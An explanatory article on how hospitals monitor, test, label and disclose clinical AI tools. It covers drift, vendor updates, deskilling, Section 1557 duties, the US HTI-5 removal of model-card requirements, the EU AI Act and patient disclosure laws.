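Health record systems can log how often clinicians dismiss an alert, and managers may use this override rate to judge whether human review is working. A high rate could mean that the tool is poor or that staff ignore good advice, while a low rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that staff accept whatever it says.

The override rate, which is the share of alerts that staff dismiss, does not show whether they dismissed the right ones. Two hypothetical wards each receive 100 sepsis alerts, 13 of them correct, and each dismisses 87, an override rate of 87%. On one ward, the nurses dismiss exactly the 87 false alerts. On the other, they dismiss alerts roughly at random, so they dismiss about 11 of the 13 correct ones and act on about 11 false ones. The rate also leaves out patients with sepsis for whom the tool raised no alert.

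To tell these wards apart, the hospital needs to know which alerts were correct. Each month, reviewers could take a random sample of alerts and judge the patient's condition without seeing what the nurse did. The expert panel in Agweyu and colleagues' Kenyan trial did something similar, which made it possible to separate unjustified decisions from reasonable ones. Such reviews take specialists' time, whereas the record system produces an override rate automatically.

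### Drift and unannounced updates

Drift is dataset shift that develops over time, as patients, treatments, equipment or record-keeping change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 during that period. Some of this variation may be chance, but a hospital that calculated only the overall figure would not have known to investigate it.

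Hospitals often cause drift themselves. A laboratory may replace an analyser, or a department may move oxygen readings to a different field in the record. The people who make such changes may not know that a model depends on the data. Zahran and colleagues recommend monitoring stroke tools for drift after changes to scanners or scanning protocols, and tracking false alerts, missed cases, treatment times and results by subgroup. To do this, the hospital needs a list of each model's inputs that the laboratory and radiology departments can see.

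The vendor may also change the model, its threshold or its inputs. If the hospital does not know the date of an update, it may combine results from two versions and calculate an accuracy that applies to neither.

Hospitals often get LLM products from outside suppliers. In a 2025 survey of US hospitals, 85% of those using generative AI had at least some from a third-party developer (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The supplier may rent its model from another company, and when that company retires a version, the supplier has to move to a new one. The supplier can also change the answers without changing the model, by rewriting the model's hidden instructions or replacing the documents that the software searches.

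A useful change notice would arrive before the update and contain:

- the old and new version numbers, the date of the switch and the reason for it
- any change to the training data, inputs, default values, threshold or intended patients
- for an LLM product, the exact underlying model, and any change to its instructions, settings or document library
- results for both versions on the same cases, including subgroups and the cases in which the output changed
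- the expected effect on the number of alerts
- whether the hospital should repeat its local validation, and how it can return to the old version

Comparing versions on the same cases matters because the overall score can rise even when an update introduces new errors. Suppose an LLM product answers 180 of 200 test questions correctly before an update and 182 afterwards. The update could have corrected 12 answers and made 10 others wrong. If several of those 10 concern drug doses in kidney disease, the update is dangerous for some patients.

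Hospitals can also check for unannounced changes to the product. They could keep a private set of questions with agreed answers, ask the product those questions every week, and investigate if its answers shift. They would need to ask each question several times, because an LLM can answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed.

### Switching a tool off

A hospital should decide before launch what result would make it suspend a tool and who can give the order. Otherwise, its committee has to set the standard after the hospital has paid for the software and staff have got used to it. The hospital also needs to know whether it can switch off one model without disabling other parts of the health record, and only the vendor may be able to answer that.

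Withdrawing a tool also carries risks. Staff may have stopped making a manual check that the software replaced, so the hospital has to restore that check when it withdraws the tool. Even a weak tool may catch some patients whom clinicians would miss, and the hospital cannot estimate how many unless it has recorded what clinicians knew before each alert. A temporary return to silent running, in which clinicians do not see the scores, can help because the hospital keeps collecting data without the scores influencing care.

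### Which hospitals test their models

In the 2025 survey, 69% of US nonfederal acute care hospitals used predictive models and 77% used generative AI. Richwine and colleagues counted tools both inside and outside the electronic health record (EHR) and included hospitals that answered "don't know" in the total. The 2024 figure for predictive models was 71%, but it covered only models linked to the EHR and excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", so the lower 2025 figure does not show a decline. Use of generative AI built into the EHR rose from 32% to 61% in a year.

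In the 2024 survey, the source of the latest national figures on local testing, Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least a few for accuracy, 74% had tested at least a few for bias, and 79% had monitored at least a few after installation. Fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models: 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring. News reports on the 2023 survey gave figures of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. These are close to that year's "all or most" results (63% and 44%), so accuracy testing did not jump from 61% to 82% in a year.

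| Hospitals with predictive models, 2024 | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| On the market-leading EHR | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| On other EHRs | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
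| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Money probably explains part of the difference between the two groups. Healthcare Dive reported that in the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to test locally. Richwine and colleagues found that, after adjustment for size and other characteristics, system members were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to have built predictive models themselves, and a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one.

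Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive models (37%, compared with 86% of system members). Among hospitals with models, 59% of independent hospitals and 24% of system members did not report testing most of them for accuracy. That is about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members. Most US hospitals belong to systems, so most of the hospitals that had models but did not report this testing do too.

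The survey may overstate local testing. The question covered evaluations using data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes even if the models had been tested only at its system's city hospital, where the patients may be quite different. About half the hospitals responded, and their answers do not show how many patients each test included. Testing may also have changed since 2024 because hospitals have added so much generative AI.

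Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that the health sector has asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for help with governance and with evaluating AI tools. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the certification is voluntary and covers several areas, including monitoring and validation of safety performance. Hospitals that already test their tools can earn it most easily, so it may do little for the rest.

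### The duty to look for discrimination

US hospitals that receive federal funds have a legal duty concerning some of these tools under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the term covers any automated or non-automated tool that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so it includes paper checklists as well as neural networks. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* lists scheduling, medical coding and staffing software among the exclusions.

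Section 92.210 of the rule (reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2024) requires a hospital to make ongoing, reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool it identifies, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Both duties have applied since 1 May 2025. HHS has not said how often a hospital must assess a tool. Epstein Becker Green's *HHS extends the antidiscrimination provisions of the Affordable Care Act* explains that small hospitals must comply too, but that HHS considers size and resources when judging what is reasonable.

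The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it can miss some harmful ones. A model might use past spending or a postcode, with no direct measure of race, and still give worse results for Black patients. The general ban on discrimination would cover that model, but hospitals would have no specific duty to look for it. Hospitals also need a list of a tool's inputs to identify it, and for bought products that list comes from the vendor. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* argues that hospitals would find it harder to comply if federal rules no longer required vendors to supply such information.

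In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and states that the rest of the rule remains in force. In June 2026, HHS announced that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and those for sex that the ruling left intact. Section 92.210 was still in the official regulations in mid-July.

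A 2026 final rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin, could weaken Section 1557's protection against biased tools. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that HHS will no longer find discrimination on the ground of disparate impact, where a neutral practice has worse effects on one group. Biased models usually do harm in this way, since few developers set out to disadvantage anyone. Section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds partly from Title VI, so the change may narrow what counts as discrimination by a tool, although the duties to identify tools and reduce risk do not mention disparate impact. Enforcement was already uncertain. The American College of Radiology wrote in 2025 that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made HHS's intentions less clear.

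For a small hospital, reasonable efforts might consist of listing its tools, asking vendors for subgroup results from larger sites, and recording what it did about any gap between subgroups. A hospital with a dozen cases a year in a minority group could rarely tell from its own data whether a tool performs worse for that group.

### Incident reports and recalls

Regulators rely heavily on reports of problems. The FDA collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries in which a device may have played a part, but they need not report malfunctions. Reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians. These duties do not cover software exempt from device law, which includes many predictive models in health records.

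Someone also has to suspect the tool before reporting it. If a sepsis model gives no alert and the patient dies, the death looks like the result of a severe infection. If a radiologist agrees with software that has missed a tumour, the hospital may record a radiologist's error, particularly because the radiologist is usually legally responsible. Weeks later, staff may be unable to find out what the screen displayed or which version of the software was running. If a sepsis model misses more cases in young patients, each missed case looks like an isolated event, and only someone who compares many records will see the pattern.

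*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning, dating from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events, and 16% of the events involved actual harm. Only 7% came from the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm. The database probably contains far more reports of unusable scans than of plausible wrong answers, because wrong answers are harder for the person operating the machine to notice, so the 82% figure does not establish that bad input data cause most AI errors. MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

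Recalls show which faults led a company or the FDA to act. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. The most common reason for recall was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Better testing might have caught some of these faults before sale, but the study cannot show that the lack of testing caused them. A device may also have no recalls because nobody has noticed its errors.

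*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a 2026 review, found that 16 of 19 AI governance frameworks called for maintenance and monitoring, and two of the national frameworks suggested a national system for tracking safety after sale. Hospitals could make such systems more useful by adding a question about AI to their incident forms and saving the AI tool's output and version with each case. Investigators could then check for a faulty output even when the person filling in the form did not suspect one.

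### Whether routine use weakens clinicians' skills

Oversight also depends on people who can recognise a wrong answer, and they may lose that ability if software does the task for them every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the live image. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

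*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such software at the end of 2021. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

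The study was observational, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the fall. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI before the software arrived. If loss of skill alone explained the fall, the software, which is meant to raise detection, would have failed to make up for it. A change in workload or in the patients would fit both results.

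Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively without them. That would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but a few weeks of unaided work might reverse it, whereas lost skill would require retraining. A study could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tracking how all of them perform without it. Results from experienced doctors also cannot show what happens to trainees, who may never learn to do the task unaided.

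*Augmentation or erosion* treats loss of skill as a separate problem from model failures that individual clinicians cannot observe. The two could make each other worse, because a radiologist who is out of practice is less likely to notice that the software has begun to miss tumours after an update. A hospital could guard against both by having clinicians do a random share of cases without AI, which would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided performance was falling. If the software does improve detection, patients in the unaided group would temporarily go without its help. For image reading, the hospital can mostly avoid this by showing the AI's marks after the radiologist has recorded an independent opinion.

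## Model labels and disclosure rules

A hospital may learn from a silent run that its sepsis model misses many young patients, but this will help a doctor on the night shift only if the doctor can see it. A label can provide this information in a short document that explains what a tool is for, how well it works and where it fails. In 2025 the US government began to require makers of certified health-record software to supply the information for such labels, but in October 2026 it decided to stop requiring it.

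### The main formats

Researchers at Google introduced the model card in 2019 as a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. They designed it mainly for other developers. Sendak and colleagues later adapted the idea for clinicians, borrowing from drug facts boxes, which explain a medicine's benefits and risks to patients. Their Model Facts label was meant to show how, when and when not to use a model's output.

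The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, publishes a longer model card for health AI. The card has entries for the developer, version, intended use, warnings, training data and maintenance, and it groups test results under usefulness, fairness and safety.

| Format | Main readers | Strength | Weakness for a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
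| Model card | Developers | Covers data, uses and performance in a page or two | Technical, with little guidance on use with patients |
| Model Facts label | Clinicians | Short, with directions and warnings | Can leave out the size and make-up of the training data |
| CHAI's card | Buyers and governance committees | Broad, including fairness and maintenance | Too long to read during a consultation |

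All three are templates, and a developer can fill them in without disclosing much. For example, a developer can list "May be less accurate in some populations" under known limits, but a doctor cannot tell from that which patients to worry about.

### A label for a fictional sepsis tool

The label below describes an invented product, WardSignal, at an invented hospital that ran it silently for three months before launch.

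| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompts staff to check an adult ward patient for sepsis. Does not diagnose sepsis or rule it out. |
| Patients | Adults on general wards. Not tested in pregnancy, in intensive care or in patients under 18. |
| Local test | 4,000 patients, March to May 2026, with scores hidden from staff. 120 had sepsis. |
| If there is an alert (score of 30 or more) | 320 patients flagged, 80 of them with sepsis. PPV 25%, so three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. |
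| If there is no alert | 40 of the 120 patients with sepsis were never flagged. Keep checking any patient who looks ill. |
| Known failures | Found only 4 of 10 cases in patients under 35. Unreliable until the first blood count is back. |
| Inputs to watch | An order for blood cultures raises the score, so a rise after your own order is not a second opinion. |
| Version and date | Version 3.2, in use since 15 June 2026. Label revised 15 June 2026 and valid only for this version. |
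| Contact | Clinical safety lead, who can switch off the alerts. |

The developer could supply the purpose, the inputs and the version number, but the hospital had to measure the positive predictive value and the missed cases. The label omits the AUROC. It shows counts as well as a percentage, so a nurse can use it without knowing what sensitivity means.

The 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from 21% to 30%, and most clinicians would respond to an alert the same way at either end. The interval for patients under 35 is much wider, from 17% to 69%, because there were only ten cases. That entry is still worth printing as a prompt to examine young patients whatever their score, but the governance committee should treat it as a question to investigate.

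A label can also become misleading after an update. If the vendor installs version 3.3 and nobody changes the label, staff will read figures that describe the previous version. The hospital therefore needs notice of updates, and someone must be responsible for withdrawing the old label.

### What clinicians asked for

Between August and November 2024, Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. Most of the interviews were in Dutch. Each participant saw the same model described in a model card, a Model Facts label and a completed checklist from TRIPOD-AI, a standard for reporting prediction models in journal papers. The researchers grouped what participants said into four themes.

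Clinicians first wanted to know whether the patient in front of them resembled the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. One clinician gave the examples of pregnancy and a body mass index over 30, which are easy to overlook in daily practice. The origin of the data mattered most when nobody had tested the model locally.

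The second theme was performance measures relevant to clinical decisions. Participants preferred sensitivity, specificity and counts of false positives to AUC alone, and clinicians wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. To help doctors notice unusual cases, the AI experts also wanted the tool to show its uncertainty for each patient, which a label can't do because it is the same for every patient.

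The third theme was warnings about limits and misuse. Experts and clinicians both wanted these to be specific, but they disagreed about how to deliver them. Some experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended population. One clinician objected that a doctor should judge whether the model applies, since a 72-year-old may be fitter than their age suggests. Clinicians were also divided about pop-up warnings, because staff who see too many stop reading them. The experts admitted that developers without clinical training struggle to tell which limits are important enough to report. Hospitals may therefore have to help write the warnings to make them useful.

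The fourth theme was access. Participants wanted the information to be always available inside the software, with a short summary first and more detail on request. Several clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about a model. One said of references to published papers, "People don't have endless time."

The participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the model card least, but considered none of the three formats sufficient. The Model Facts example omitted the size of the training set, the inclusion and exclusion criteria and the balance of patient groups, all of which the TRIPOD-AI example included. One clinician would have used TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts to apply the model in the clinic.

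These preferences are a rough guide to design. The researchers showed the formats in a fixed order and deliberately varied the layout, using bullet points in one, prose in another and a table in a third. A participant who preferred Model Facts may have liked its layout rather than its contents. All eight clinicians worked in specialist centres. The researchers had invited 26, and eight declined for lack of time. Those who declined may resemble the typical user of a label more closely than those who took part.

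Participants in the study made no decisions about patients, so it cannot show whether a label prevents errors. Mingels and colleagues also cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which participants did not understand the Model Facts table on performance and validation. Even the format that clinicians liked best may therefore fail to convey the most important figures.

### Who needs which item

Many disagreements about labels arise because one document has to serve readers with different jobs. A buyer compares products before the hospital owns any. A governance committee decides whether to keep a product and how to monitor it. A clinician decides whether to act on a single result, often within a minute or two.

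| Item | Buyer | Governance committee | Clinician at the moment of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | Rules out unsuitable products | Checks that wards use the tool as intended | Decides whether the tool applies to this patient |
| Training data | Compares them with local patients | Chooses which groups to test | Needs them mainly if there has been no local test |
| Inputs and the definition of a case | Checks that the hospital records the inputs in time | Watches for changes in those records | Needs to know if an order can raise the score |
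| Results from other hospitals | Compares products | Sets expectations for the local test | Rarely needs them |
| Local PPV and missed cases | Usually has none yet | Sets the threshold and decides whether to suspend the tool | Decides how much weight to give an alert or its absence |
| Known failures | Asks for a correction or a lower price | Plans extra monitoring | Knows which outputs to distrust |
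| Version and date | Negotiates notice of updates | Keeps results for each version separate | Checks that the label is current |
| Developer and funding | Looks for conflicts of interest | Knows whom to contact | Rarely needs them |

The clinician's column would fit on a few lines next to the score, with the rest behind a link. This is close to the layered design the Dutch participants wanted, and it would require less attention than showing everyone the whole card.

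The 2026 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues found a benefit from accuracy cues that varied from one recommendation to the next. Because a label cannot vary this way, the result is not evidence that labels help.

### The US requirement

ONC created the requirement through HTI-1, a rule for its programme that certifies health-record software. The rule revised the certification criterion for "decision support interventions", ONC's term for CDS (ONC, 2024). According to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023), the revised criterion replaced an older one for CDS on 1 January 2025. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system, so the criterion reached nearly all of them.

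For tools that follow written rules, the older criterion already covered the supporting publication, the developer, the funding source and the release date. According to HIMSS, HTI-1 added further items, including whether a tool uses demographic data, data on social circumstances or assessments of a patient's health.

Predictive models had a much longer list of source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31. They covered who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and how it would be maintained and monitored. These attributes make up most of a model card, and both officials and critics came to call them that.

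The rule also required software to let authorised users view and change source attributes. A hospital could therefore record its own information about a tool, such as a local PPV, beside the vendor's. Developers did not have to supply local results, so this use depended on hospitals doing the testing.

Under separate risk-management duties, developers had to analyse and reduce risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy for each predictive tool they supplied. They also had to publish a summary of these practices and keep it and the source attributes up to date. An audit of 35 developers found that many of the published summaries were incomplete.

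### The removal

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements as part of HTI-5, a wider plan to cut the certification programme. The decision-support criterion had been in force for just under a year. The agency received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

ONC announced the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It takes effect on 28 December. As the National Law Review (2026) sets out, it deletes four sets of provisions on decision support:

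- the duty to support source attributes
- the duty to let users view and change them
- the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools
- the duty to keep reviewing and updating this information

The software must still let users give feedback on rule-based advice, but ONC did not restore the older criterion, so certification will require less disclosure than it did before HTI-1. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the removal covers every source attribute for both rule-based and predictive tools, so even the developer's name and the date of a rule are no longer required.

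ONC adopted its proposal on model cards but scaled back much of the rest of the plan. It removed only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to cut, and it kept all the privacy and security criteria.

#### The agency's reasons

ONC gave several reasons. Developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the source attributes, and the agency said it had no public evidence of anyone using one. The proposal also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

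Developers of certified software also complained of unequal treatment, because the rule did not cover companies that sold similar models directly to hospitals. The complaint is fair, and the gap also matters for patients, whose risk does not depend on which company supplied the score. Ending the duty for everyone makes the treatment equal, but extending it to those companies would too. ONC could not easily have extended it, because its programme covers only developers who seek certification.

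The last reason was cost. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the whole rule would save an estimated $1.55 billion. ONC had estimated that the proposal would save $1.53 billion, even though it would have removed more than twice as many criteria. Either the criteria ONC kept cost little to meet, or ONC changed its method of estimating savings. Either way, readers cannot tell from the total how much model cards cost.

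Hospitals will probably receive little of the saving. ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will spend it on innovation instead of cutting prices. When commenters warned that vendors could sell the removed functions back as premium features, the agency replied that customers were probably paying for them already and might now see a separate price. A separate price would help a hospital that can compare prices and switch vendors, but changing a record system is slow and expensive.

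#### The objections

The American Hospital Association supported the aim of removing duplicate criteria but asked ONC to leave the decision-support criterion unchanged. Hospital and clinician commenters argued that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would shift to them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). They have a point, because a developer can describe its training data once for all its customers, whereas 500 hospitals without that description would each have to ask the same questions.

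Radiologists objected as well. The rule had a limited effect on their work, since most image-reading tools are sold separately from the record system and many are FDA-regulated devices. But record vendors also supply models that use imaging reports, and a radiologist who is sent a patient because of such a model's risk score also needs to know what the score means.

In a February letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label and called them one of the most significant federal safeguards on AI in health care. That may be an accurate description of the law, since few other federal rules required a health-record company to describe its models. But it overstates what is known about safety, because nobody has shown that the safeguard prevented an injury.

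### Whether anyone used the source attributes

In its central argument, ONC infers a lack of use from a lack of evidence. Its first claim, that most clinicians did not read the source attributes, is probably true. The Dutch clinicians expected to have little time for such reading, and the kidney transplant trial also supports the claim. Developers had an interest in reporting low use, but they were also best placed to measure it because their software can record who opens a page.

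Someone may still have used the information. A purchasing committee might read the source attributes once and reject a model trained only on outpatients, which could affect thousands of admissions. A count of clinical users would hardly reflect this. The committee would have no reason to publish its decision, and its vendor contract might forbid it.

The absence of evidence tells us more when the evidence was likely to appear. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that hospital committees use source attributes, and a 10% chance that proof would be published within a year if they do. If no proof appears, their estimate should fall only from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). If ONC had required vendors to report page views by type of user, or had surveyed committees, any use would have been much more likely to show up, and finding none would have been much stronger evidence that committees don't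 use source attributes.

A year was also a short trial. Hospitals keep record systems for many years, and some committees may not have had a relevant model to choose in 2025. Staff first had to learn that the information existed. By the time ONC published the final rule, the requirement had been in force for almost 22 months, which is a fairer trial but still little time to design, carry out and publish a study.

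At least one hospital governance guide, *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, makes the source attributes a required item on the checklist for any clinical AI tool bought from a vendor. The guide is advice and does not establish that hospitals followed it, but it shows a plausible use of the attributes that figures on clinicians' reading would not capture.

Doctors may also make little use of the disclosures because the content is poor. A doctor who opens a page and reads that the developer "monitors performance regularly" has little reason to open the next one. If poor content is the cause, the remedy would be a shorter list with exact figures. ONC's evidence is not enough to tell whether disclosure is a bad idea or has been carried out badly.

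Elsewhere in HTI-5, ONC argued that functions already well established in the market, such as recording family health history, would survive without a requirement. This argument is much weaker for source attributes, which were new and, by the agency's own account, in little demand. A vendor will be tempted to stop maintaining a page its customers do not read. Some documentation may survive anyway, since Epic was writing model briefs for its customers well before the rule.

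The rule's supporters also lack evidence. No trial has compared hospitals with and without source attributes, and most arguments for the attributes, including the ones above, concern what a careful reader could do with the information. An agency can reasonably ask for proof before it makes an industry spend money. But ONC could have kept the requirement for a few items and measured their use, which will be impossible once vendors stop producing the information.

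ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, including HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether these rules would include any new duty to disclose.

### What developers must still disclose

HTI-5 removes one source of information, and several others remain. Each covers only some of the tools that clinicians use.

#### Device labelling

The FDA requires prescription device makers to give professional users the information they need to use the product safely, including its indications, hazards, contraindications and precautions. In nonbinding draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025, the agency recommended that this labelling also describe the model, its data, its performance and its limits, and included an example model card. Labelling goes to the buyer, so a hospital that owns a device may have better information than the public summary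 contains, and its staff should ask to see the labelling.

These duties do not apply to software outside device law, for which FDA only recommends disclosure. For an exempt predictive model in a health record, HTI-1 was often the only federal rule with a fixed list of facts to disclose.

#### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, usually a hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They have to cover:

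- the intended purpose, and any foreseeable use or misuse that could create a risk
- the accuracy the deployer can expect, with the measures used to test it and the circumstances that could change it
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and relevant facts about the training and test data
- any features that help users explain or interpret the output
- planned changes to the system, the measures for human oversight, and the maintenance and logging it needs

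This is close to the old US list but covers more about use after installation. The phrase "where appropriate" gives providers some room to leave out subgroup results. Providers must give the instructions to the deployer but need not publish them. The Act also does not require a hospital to pass the key facts to the ward in a form that nurses can read quickly.

This duty, like the Act's rules on human oversight, is not due to apply to AI medical devices until August 2028. Once it does, a company that sells the same product in Europe and the United States will have written the document for its European customers. An American hospital could ask for a copy, which the company could provide at almost no cost.

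#### State and civil rights law

Most state laws on medical AI govern what clinicians and hospitals tell patients, and do little to make developers inform hospitals. One exception is a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Such a summary may list broad types of text, but a doctor could not tell from it whether the model was trained on a withdrawn guideline.

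Section 1557 still requires hospitals to look for tools that use inputs such as race or age, but developers of certified software no longer have to list those inputs. HTI-5 also leaves the information-blocking rules in force, but these concern access to patients' electronic health information, so a hospital could not normally use them to obtain a model's test results.

#### Contracts

For many US hospitals, the contract will now decide what they learn about a model. Lawyers writing for Legal 500 advise them to review their licences and service agreements. A hospital could keep most of what HTI-1 gave it, and fill some of the gaps, by asking for:

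- the full list of former source attributes, completed for the version it is buying, with a clear statement wherever the developer has never measured something
- results by age, sex and ethnic group, with the number of cases behind each figure
- the same information from any company that supplies the underlying model
- a revised label with each update
- permission to show all of this to every clinician and to publish the results of local tests
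- the right to suspend payment or leave the contract if the information proves false

The first item is the most useful for the effort it takes, because a developer that complied with HTI-1 has already written the answers. A refusal to share them would therefore be informative. Permission to pass the answers on matters nearly as much, because doctors cannot use a label that only the IT department may read.

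Contracts are a poor substitute for a common rule in other ways. A large hospital system can insist on disclosure terms, but an independent hospital with one possible supplier may have to accept the standard agreement. Independent hospitals are also the least likely to test models themselves. If each contract requires different facts, nobody can compare products across hospitals. Small hospitals could reduce both problems by buying as a group and using one template, such as CHAI's card.

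### Notices to patients and marks in the record

States have been more active on another kind of disclosure, telling patients that a clinician or hospital is using AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice isn't required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

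Texas has two laws on disclosing the use of AI in health care. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows clinicians to use AI for diagnosis but requires them to tell patients they are using it and to review the records it creates. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

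These laws serve a patient's interest in knowing how a doctor reached a decision. There is no good evidence that they reduce clinicians' errors, and the way they work gives little reason to expect it. A patient who is told that "AI may be used in your care" does not learn which tool is used, for which decision, or how often it is wrong. A few patients may ask a question that makes the doctor look again, or supply a fact the software lacked, but most cannot check a sepsis score any better than the doctor can.

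California's exception could even encourage hasty review. A clinic that dislikes the notice can avoid it by having a nurse approve each message, and a nurse with 80 drafts to approve may read them quickly. Automation bias may also make the nurse less likely to catch mistakes, yet the patient receives the AI-written message with no notice. The law would protect patients better if clinics had to sample approved messages and count the mistakes reviewers missed.

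Marks on AI-generated content in the record reach the clinician more directly. Suppose an AI tool drafts a note after a consultation and writes that a patient has no drug allergies, although nobody asked. The next doctor to open the record will probably take the sentence as a colleague's finding. A mark beside it could prompt the doctor to ask the patient before prescribing penicillin. The California and Texas laws do not require such a mark on each passage. The Texas duty to review records comes closest to requiring one, but a later reader cannot see how careful the review was.

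If AI drafts nine notes in ten, readers may soon stop noticing a small symbol on each one, just as they stop noticing frequent alerts. The symbol also gives them no reason to doubt one sentence more than another. A more useful mark would separate statements that a clinician had confirmed from those that nobody had checked, and keep the tool's name and version with the text. Even if readers ignored it, investigators could later use it to trace an error, and developers could use it to avoid training new models on an older model's mistakes.

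A hospital or university could test this cheaply. Researchers would plant a few errors in clinical notes and randomly assign clinicians to see no marks, a general mark on every AI-written note, or marks only on unconfirmed statements. They would then count the errors clinicians caught and the correct statements they rechecked needlessly. Neither patient notices nor record marks have yet been shown to affect provider error.
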